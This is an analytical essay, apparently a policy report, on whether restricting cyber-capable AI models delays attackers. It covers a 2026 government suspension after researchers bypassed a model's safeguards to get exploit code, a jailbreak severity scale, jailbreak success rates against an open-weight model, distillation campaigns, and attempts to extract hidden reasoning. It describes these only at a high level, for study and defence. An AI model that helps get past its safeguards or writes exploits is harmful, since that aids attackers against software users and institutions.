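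The developer can widen the gap again by improving the restricted model. If that model can write 90 exploits, restricting it withholds 40 from attackers. But attackers can still write the other 50 without it, and those may be all they need against a hospital that runs old software.

A rival company's hosted model can also narrow the gap, but the rival can tighten its safeguards later. Nobody can tighten the safeguards on an open-weight model once people have copies, so the level of skill available from open-weight models only goes up.

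### The June 2026 suspension

The US government and Anthropic clashed over whether to judge a gate by what it withholds. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

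According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. A report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, had prompted the directive. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

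Anthropic didn't deny that the bypass worked, but argued that attackers would gain nothing from it because other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. In later tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

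Kimi matters most in that comparison because no government order could recall the copies people had already downloaded. The US government could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but if Kimi could do everything in the Amazon report, attackers could still do the same things without Fable 5.

However, the comparison covers only what the bypass produced in one report, which may be less than it could have produced. Any competent model can find an easy flaw, so someone would have to try the bypass on targets that defeat weaker models to learn whether it opened up the skills that set Mythos apart. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such skills, but the company made this assessment itself while trying to get its best models back on sale.

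The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

The government's public comments focused more on the settlement than on the original danger. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations, which GovConWire describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's announcement that officials had worked with Anthropic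 "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity who advised two earlier presidents, thought the order's wording hid its purpose. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that the administration's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included", and that export law was just the means available.

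The government's caution is defensible because it learned of a working bypass within days of the launch, before anyone had published a comparison with weaker models. If the bypass had opened up Mythos's ability to write difficult exploits, every day of access would have mattered. But that doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders could use and whose cyber safeguards had already been lifted. Dozens of security experts and executives wrote in an open letter that the ban could slow people trying to fix flaws before criminals exploited them.

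Both models returned on 1 July. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic therefore made its public model less useful to defenders to block something that, according to Anthropic's own tests, anyone could do with an open-weight model.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model. A client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic warned that if governments recalled models over every narrow bypass, developers would have to stop releasing them, because no safeguard in the industry prevents every bypass.

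### Scoring a bypass against other tools

The industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to determine its level.

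| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do the same, or an expert must sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
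| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain over existing tools, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0, even if it is simple and public and works on everything. These tools include security scanners, public collections of exploits and other companies' AI models.

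Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the draft scale would treat the jailbreak as serious. A jailbreak that led to the same finding today would rate 0, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would rate 0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. That is unsurprising, since Anthropic wrote the scale in response to the dispute. Measuring against existing tools is still sensible and fits the definition of uplift. But the rating depends heavily on who chooses the tools and how hard they try to get good results from them. A developer that wants a low rating has an incentive to search thoroughly for a weaker model that can match the jailbroken one.

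The scores set a minimum level, which assessors can raise for other reasons, such as when a jailbreak combines with "other open findings" to create a materially worse risk. This partly accounts for recombination, since two minor jailbreaks might cover different steps of the same attack. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that Mythos Preview could similarly chain together several less serious software bugs.

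The provision still compares jailbreaks with other jailbreaks. Someone who combines a general-access model's permitted answers with an open-weight model's work hasn't jailbroken anything, so there is no finding to rate. The scale can help a company decide which weakness in its safeguards to fix first, but it wasn't designed to measure how much an attacker can do without bypassing them.

### How far open-weight models trail

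The usual way to measure the gap is to test an open-weight model, find the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between their releases. A lag of six months means the public can now download a model about as skilled as the best closed models were six months ago.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, on 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out in February. On simulated networks it did only as well as Opus 4.5, which came out the previous November. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened.

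AISI considers its results on networks weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, as a motivated attacker would, so it probably slightly underestimated what they can do.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber skill similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI combined several tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that didn't all take the same tests. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones in ExploitBench, the test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, a restricted model at the time.

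Mythos Preview, announced in April, had moved the frontier much further than four months of progress ordinarily would. The four-month lag behind Opus 4.6 therefore hid a large difference in skill between open-weight models and the frontier. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its figures how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

Kimi K3 came next, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the frontier. On ExploitBench, it did not reach the last milestone, running its own code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to between step 28 and step 29.

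Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. In April, only Mythos Preview had done so. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if someone gave it a way in. So by late July, a model whose developer planned to publish its weights could carry out an attack that needed no difficult exploit, though it still could not write such exploits.

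GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They believe this is the most important respect in which to compare the two models. They also found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get past. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and had predicted that such models would soon spread, so it isn't a neutral judge. However, Fasano and colleagues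 cite a separate assessment by CAISI, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Epoch AI's estimate is less dramatic. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be true, because the index averages over many kinds of task and GLM-5.3 may have caught up faster at writing exploits than at other tasks.

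Lyptus Research also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, using 291 tasks and the time each would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that open models trailed by about 5.7 months, and that the length of task the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. These figures imply that an open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model.

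| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag behind the closed frontier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Short cyber tasks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | Simulated networks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Several tests combined |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 5.7 months | Tasks timed by human effort |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Index of cyber ability |
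| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | About 5 months | Building complete exploits |

The estimates all fall between four and seven months, which is fairly close agreement given how different the methods are. Figures for general AI ability cover a wider range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, whereas CAISI (2026) found in May that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. Using either figure for cyber skills would be a mistake.

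The lag between open-weight and restricted models is smallest on the day an open-weight model is released, and it can then widen until the next one comes out. If Fasano and colleagues are right, GLM-5.3 was still at roughly the level in early December that Mythos Preview had reached eight months before. By then, vetted users had moved on to Mythos 5.2.

### Making up the difference with money

An attacker can partly make up for an older model by letting it work for longer. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is more than a threefold increase, while the lag between open and closed models corresponds to only a twofold difference. GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, and an open one might gain less from the extra tokens. But a developer that compares open and closed models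 at the same token budget will probably overestimate how much capability it withholds by restricting access, because an attacker may be willing to use more tokens.

Open-weight models also cost less to run. AISI calculated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those figures are based on the prices of the developers' own services, where the developer might notice an attack. Someone who wants privacy has to buy or rent hardware, and GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, is far too big for an ordinary home computer. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, which a criminal gang could also rent.

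So expense is a weaker obstacle than it seemed when only closed models had these skills. It probably still stops a curious teenager, but it may not for long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year.

### Whether small models had the skill already

AISLE, a security firm, argued in April 2026 that restricting access to Mythos Preview kept less capability out of reach than Anthropic implied. It claimed that small open models could recognise flaws that Mythos had found. If those models could also have found the flaws on their own, restricting vulnerability finding would have been pointless from the start.

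Critics objected that AISLE had shown the models where to look. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that sees only that function may well spot the flaw. But if it wrongly reports flaws in 5% of the sound functions, a search of the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms and one real discovery. On a test that includes only the flawed function, this model would score the same as one that finds the flaw and almost never raises a false alarm.

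The objection limits what AISLE's result can prove, but recognizing a vulnerability is still useful to an attacker. Small models are cheap enough to run on every function in turn, and ordinary testing software could filter out many false alarms. An attacker may also know roughly where to look because a recent fix changed a few lines of the program. AISLE's conditions are fairly realistic for such an attacker.

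The strongest evidence that open-weight models now have the harder skill comes from this situation. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model produced working exploits for six recent Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Such an exploit could have exposed a user's private files and saved passwords.

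This weakens one of the best arguments for restricting a model. In June and July, Mythos 5's clearest lead over Anthropic's general models was in writing exploits against a modern browser, a task Kimi K3 couldn't complete in July. A month later, anyone could download a model that did it. GLM-5.3 could see from the fixes where the flaws were, so the result doesn't show that it can find subtle flaws unaided. A restricted model may still be much better at that.

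### What defenders did with the head start

If the aim is delay, restricting access to Mythos Preview worked for almost five months, from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. AISI calls such a lag "a preparation time". Its value depends on how many flaws defenders found and repaired before it ended.

About 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by 22 May, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*, and by July the verified total had passed 129,000. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single version of Firefox. It had earlier used Opus 4.6, a public model, to find 22 security-sensitive bugs in a previous version. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the difference suggests that the restricted model helped it find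 vulnerabilities it would otherwise have missed.

But the larger totals include every flaw found, whether or not it was repaired. Mozilla employs its own engineers and can send updates directly to its users, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who might receive more reports from an AI in a week than they used to get in a year.

Defenders' head start protects users more when repairs are faster. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate for five months before attackers get an equally good model, and each flaw takes two months to repair on users' machines. By then, users are safe from the flaws found in the first three months, or 60% of the total. If repairs take four months, the share drops to 20%, even with the same models and the same gate.

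### From a published fix to a repaired machine

Fixes also give attackers information. When a developer publishes one, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was. This used to require scarce expertise, but a frontier model can now do much of the work.

In June, Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos Preview could turn fixes into attacks, using flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. It produced 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. For Windows, whose source code is secret, it produced 8 from 21, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest took 5.7 hours. Anthropic found that its public models could also build some exploits, though fewer, when their safeguards were switched off.

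Few organisations can install an update in 5.7 hours. Their staff often have to test it first in case it crashes something, and many updates require taking a system out of service. Axios notes that most attacks already use known flaws that the victim hasn't repaired. If attackers can write exploits faster, they can attack more of these organisations before they update.

In the work of Ament and colleagues, the danger began earlier, because Firefox fixes were public before any user could install them. A user who accepted every update at once would still have been exposed. Only Mozilla could have prevented this, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

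Glasswing's success may therefore have made the problem worse for a while. Every repair its partners make to open-source software gives attackers a public clue to the flaw, and there are tens of thousands of these repairs. This mattered less while only vetted users had a model that could exploit the flaws cheaply. It has mattered more since August, above all for flaws that defenders found during the head start and are still repairing.

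The delay still has some value. Without it, attackers and defenders would have started searching the same unrepaired software at the same time, and attackers need only one flaw that defenders have missed or not yet fixed. But AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing fixes.

### Whether the alarm was justified

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. Some commentators had predicted disaster if criminals got hold of that model. Lambert pointed out that GLM-5.3 was by all measures as capable as Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little seemed to have changed.

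Lambert (2026) sounds less sure in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. By then, a wave of critical flaws in GitLab and other popular software had given the month the nickname "Black October", and emergency responders were under strain. Lambert still expected open-weight models to speed up existing trends more than transform them, but was "nervous" about that view. Lambert also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal who has one for Firefox, for example, still has to get victims to the right website.

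The calm in September is weaker evidence than Lambert first thought, because GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software with Mythos Preview. If the same skill had become public in April, far more flaws would still have been unrepaired. The calm may mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay worked.

October is just as hard to interpret, because reported flaws would surge if attackers were getting stronger, but also if defenders were searching more thoroughly than ever. Thefts and break-ins would be better evidence, particularly if investigators could identify which models the attackers used, though that is hard when a model runs on private hardware.

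### The dispute over publishing weights

AISI's main worry about open-weight models is that the developer can't add safeguards or withdraw a model after publishing it. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Defenders gain from open weights too. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its code to an outside company, adapt the model to its own systems, and count on still having it next year. Users of a hosted model can lose access, as the June suspension showed. Stokel-Walker suggests that sudden withdrawals could push companies outside the United States towards weaker tools or Chinese models.

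Staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 while fighting off a break-in. The company's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes, considers this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

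Their disagreement is about how fast attackers and defenders can use the same tool, and the evidence on repairs favours Papadatos for now. Attackers need only hours to turn a fix into an exploit, while many organisations take far longer to install the fix. That could change if AI also learns to test and install updates safely. Papadatos's argument is also stronger against publishing models that write exploits than against publishing those that only find flaws. Cisco's open-weight Antares models search code for vulnerabilities, and a small company with no security staff might benefit greatly from them.

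Z.ai's two-week wait was a compromise between these positions. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in that time, before everyone else could download it. Two weeks is enough to find and repair a few urgent flaws, but far too short for most organisations to install the repairs. A developer could instead hold the weights back for six months and then publish them. This would preserve most of the benefits AISI describes, but rivals might publish first.

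### Limits on Chinese models

American rules would have little direct effect on GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, because Chinese companies make them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models also reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models. How long future restricted models keep their lead depends a good deal on what the Chinese government allows.

The Chinese government's position on open-weight models has been ambiguous. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a promise that open releases would continue. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable. Chinese policy gives development and security equal weight, and Webster concludes that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance them in this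 case.

On 16 October, China proposed limiting exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Companies would have to register certain exports in advance until the government settles the final list.

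The Chinese draft applies when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but it exempts foreigners who use a model through an online service. The American order in June did nearly the opposite by cutting foreigners off from a hosted service. The Chinese approach makes some sense for preventing misuse, because a company can monitor how people use its service but not how they use a copy of the model. The draft's effect on open-weight models will depend on whether officials treat posting weights on a public website as an export.

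So far they have enforced it lightly. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax soon got clearance to offer their models abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". A stricter final version could delay the successors of GLM-5.3 but couldn't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people outside China already have.

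## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

The fifth premise is that nobody can copy a restricted skill from a model's answers. If it is false, each stronger model a developer releases also helps its rivals catch up, which shortens defenders' head start. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, got there partly by copying American models.

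### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the teacher answers that a length check caused a program to crash, while the student gives that answer a probability of only 2%. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise that probability. After many thousands of these adjustments, the student tends to answer new questions much as the teacher would.

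If x is the question and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to each of the teacher's tokens, given the question and the earlier tokens. The sum is zero only if the student assigns probability 1 to every token the teacher wrote. The teacher's parameters don't appear in the sum, so someone can copy a model without stealing its parameters.

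The student can therefore learn from the teacher only what is in its answers. If the teacher never answers questions about browser exploits, the student gets no training on them. Lee and colleagues relied on this to make unlearning last, but their student started with random parameters. A company that copies a rival's model usually starts with a capable model of its own, already trained on a great deal of text about software and security. Training on the teacher's answers may make that model better at using this knowledge, so it could gain skills that never appeared in the answers.

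An answer reveals much more if it includes the model's reasoning. The answer to a debugging question may be one corrected line of code, whereas the reasoning shows which explanations the model tried and why it dropped them. A student model trained only on corrected lines has to infer the method. Most of the campaigns Anthropic has described targeted the reasoning.

### What a student learns

Early evidence suggested that a model trained on another model's answers learns mostly its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training examples didn't cover.

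In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek got much better results by copying its own reasoning model, R1. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's reasoning. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, the model solved 47.0%. The smaller models used in 2025 were stronger before this training than those used in 2023, so the reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. Results in mathematics also may not carry over to attacking a defended network.

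In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House still took the older view, writing that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) quotes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* and replies that it had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, another Z.ai model. Later evidence favours Lebovic. GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for recent versions of Firefox, which is hard to explain away as the result of selective benchmarks. This shows that Z.ai's models are good, but it doesn't show that distillation is the reason.

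In a September report on the misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) says its own experiments show that a model distilled from a frontier model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities, including cyber ones, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also found that distillation could greatly improve a student model's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the alleged campaigns collected. "Can help" might mean a small improvement or a large one, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer. If the finding is right, a developer can't prevent a cyber skill from being copied just by watching for cyber questions.

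A student model doesn't automatically inherit its teacher's safeguards. A safety classifier is a separate system, and whoever copies the teacher has no reason to collect its refusals. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. Z.ai could have built stronger protections for GLM-5.3, but anyone could have removed them once it published the weights.

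### The alleged campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. In September it accused seven companies, including the same three.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February account | Exchanges with Claude, September account |
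|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

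The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. The comparison is a poor measure of growth, because the figures cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the traffic. The totals also overstate how much material the companies copied. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

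Copying can start almost as soon as a model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Restricting a model delays this kind of copying until the developer offers the public a similar one. Anthropic did that with Fable 5, about two months after Mythos Preview.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through technical records, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same people at work. Outsiders can't check most of this, but OpenAI has also complained of distillation since early 2025, and Google published its own account of the problem this year. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond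 to Axios. Opus 4.8 came out only about three weeks before GLM-5.2, so it could have contributed only to the last stage of training.

The American government has gone further than the companies. The Next Web quotes the April memorandum as accusing China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), from the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese firms. It called distillation the core of their development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

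Some of the dates in that advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek copied American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and another model, V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Even so, the error is a reason to be cautious about their claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese firms' work, which is much harder to establish than the claim that distillation happened.

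Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's government responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

### Copying the restricted model's cyber answers

The most direct way to copy Mythos's offensive skill would be to collect its answers to offensive requests. Only vetted users can get those answers, and Anthropic keeps a record of nearly all of them for 30 days. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Z.ai was extracting Claude's reasoning. If the 75 people whom a Red Team member may admit had that many exchanges in ten days, each would average about 1,000 a day.

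Such a volume of requests might not reveal a copier by itself, since an agent that scans a large program also makes many. But the copier would have passed an identity check and would lose the account if a reviewer recognised the copying. Fraudsters who copy the public models can replace a banned account with another, whereas a member of the verification programme would have to get a new organisation approved.

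Vetting cannot fully prevent copying. In February Anthropic listed security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened its checks on them. A genuine member might also keep transcripts of its work, which a thief could steal without contacting Anthropic. The few organisations exempt from data retention are the weakest point.

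Some of what Mythos produces becomes public anyway. When Mozilla repairs a flaw that Mythos found, anyone can read the repair, and other developers can train on it. A repair shows what was wrong with the code but not how Mythos found the flaw or would have exploited it, so it is probably a poor substitute for a transcript, though there are now tens of thousands of repairs.

The campaigns that Anthropic attributed in September targeted its Opus models, not Mythos. Vetting may have made Mythos too hard to reach, or the copiers may already have been getting most of what they wanted from Opus.

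### Copying ordinary programming and reasoning

A general-access model answers millions of harmless programming questions. Anyone can collect those answers, and a developer can't block the questions without ruining its product. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Those requests came from people doing ordinary work, so they looked like normal use.

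Training a model on Claude's ordinary answers undermines the restriction only if programming skill brings cyber skill with it. Judging by Opus 5, this largely holds for finding software flaws but less so for finishing exploits. If copying works the same way, the trained model should become good at finding flaws first.

GLM-5.3 fits that pattern. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% at reproducing known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Z.ai calls the cyber skills "emergent", meaning that they appeared in the later stages of training, which didn't aim to produce them. Anthropic says that Z.ai deliberately tried to copy the cyber skills of American models before the release. If so, Z.ai copied security work as well as ordinary answers, and GLM-5.3 isn't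 evidence of what copying ordinary answers alone does.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be a better example. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, whose classifiers withhold most offensive answers. K3 completed no exploits on ExploitBench in July, so any data Moonshot took from Fable did not give it the ability to write difficult exploits. Fable had been available for only a few weeks by then, with a long interruption, and a longer campaign might have achieved more.

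K3 could still attack a small, poorly defended network. That ability may have come from copying, from Moonshot's own work or from both. Any copied part may have come entirely from answers that contained nothing for a cyber classifier to block, which would be a problem for anyone trying to confine offensive skill.

### Copying from a model that blocks dangerous answers

A copier might also try to get the dangerous skill itself from a model such as Fable. The classifiers remove the most useful training examples, such as exploits, but the answers they allow may still carry some of the restricted knowledge. In hazardous chemistry, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that open models could close about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model by training on a safeguarded model's answers.

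That figure may not apply to cyber skills. A coding agent can test and correct its own work, so it might need less help from a teacher model. But a difficult exploit fails completely if one step is wrong, so recovering 40% of the gap in average quality might produce very few working exploits.

Z.ai's attempt to copy Fable is the best real-world evidence. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but eventually gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which Anthropic doesn't name, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Most of the copied security work came from the other company's model, and Z.ai used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that work.

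If this account is accurate, Fable's classifiers protected Fable against a well-equipped company. They did much less to stop the skill from spreading, since Z.ai still went on to release a model that Anthropic itself compares with Mythos Preview. One developer's safeguards can lead a copier to turn to the least protected models that are good enough. Here those included Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, which has no classifiers that block cyber requests. Anthropic could have added them fairly easily, but it had no control over the other company's model, from which Z.ai took most of what it wanted.

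### Defences and their effects

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier for distillation as well as ones for cyber and biology. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. This keeps Fable's best answers from anyone trying to copy it, but they still get good answers from Opus, and Opus models were the main target of the campaigns. Rerouting is a sensible way to treat users who may be innocent. When Anthropic confidently links requests to a campaign, it blocks the answers and bans the accounts.

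Anthropic also hides Claude's original reasoning and shows users a summary, which is less useful for training another model. Later changes in Fable 5.1 made it harder to trick the model into revealing the original. But hiding the reasoning prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer.

Account checks are the other main defence. Anthropic looks for groups of linked accounts, tries to identify the company behind them, and may require suspicious users to prove their identity. Since February, it has shared technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. This sharing works better against copying than it would against recombination, because a company that copies models on this scale leaves a pattern in the traffic.

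In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were collecting around 90 to 99 percent less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its system wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of innocent traffic.

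The fall is impressive, but it covers only the extraction that Anthropic can see, and it doesn't mean that students learn 90% less. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 90%, 15 million would have remained, almost as many as all three companies had in February. Anthropic found that even smaller collections can improve a student a good deal, so a fall of 99% would be far more valuable than one of 90%.

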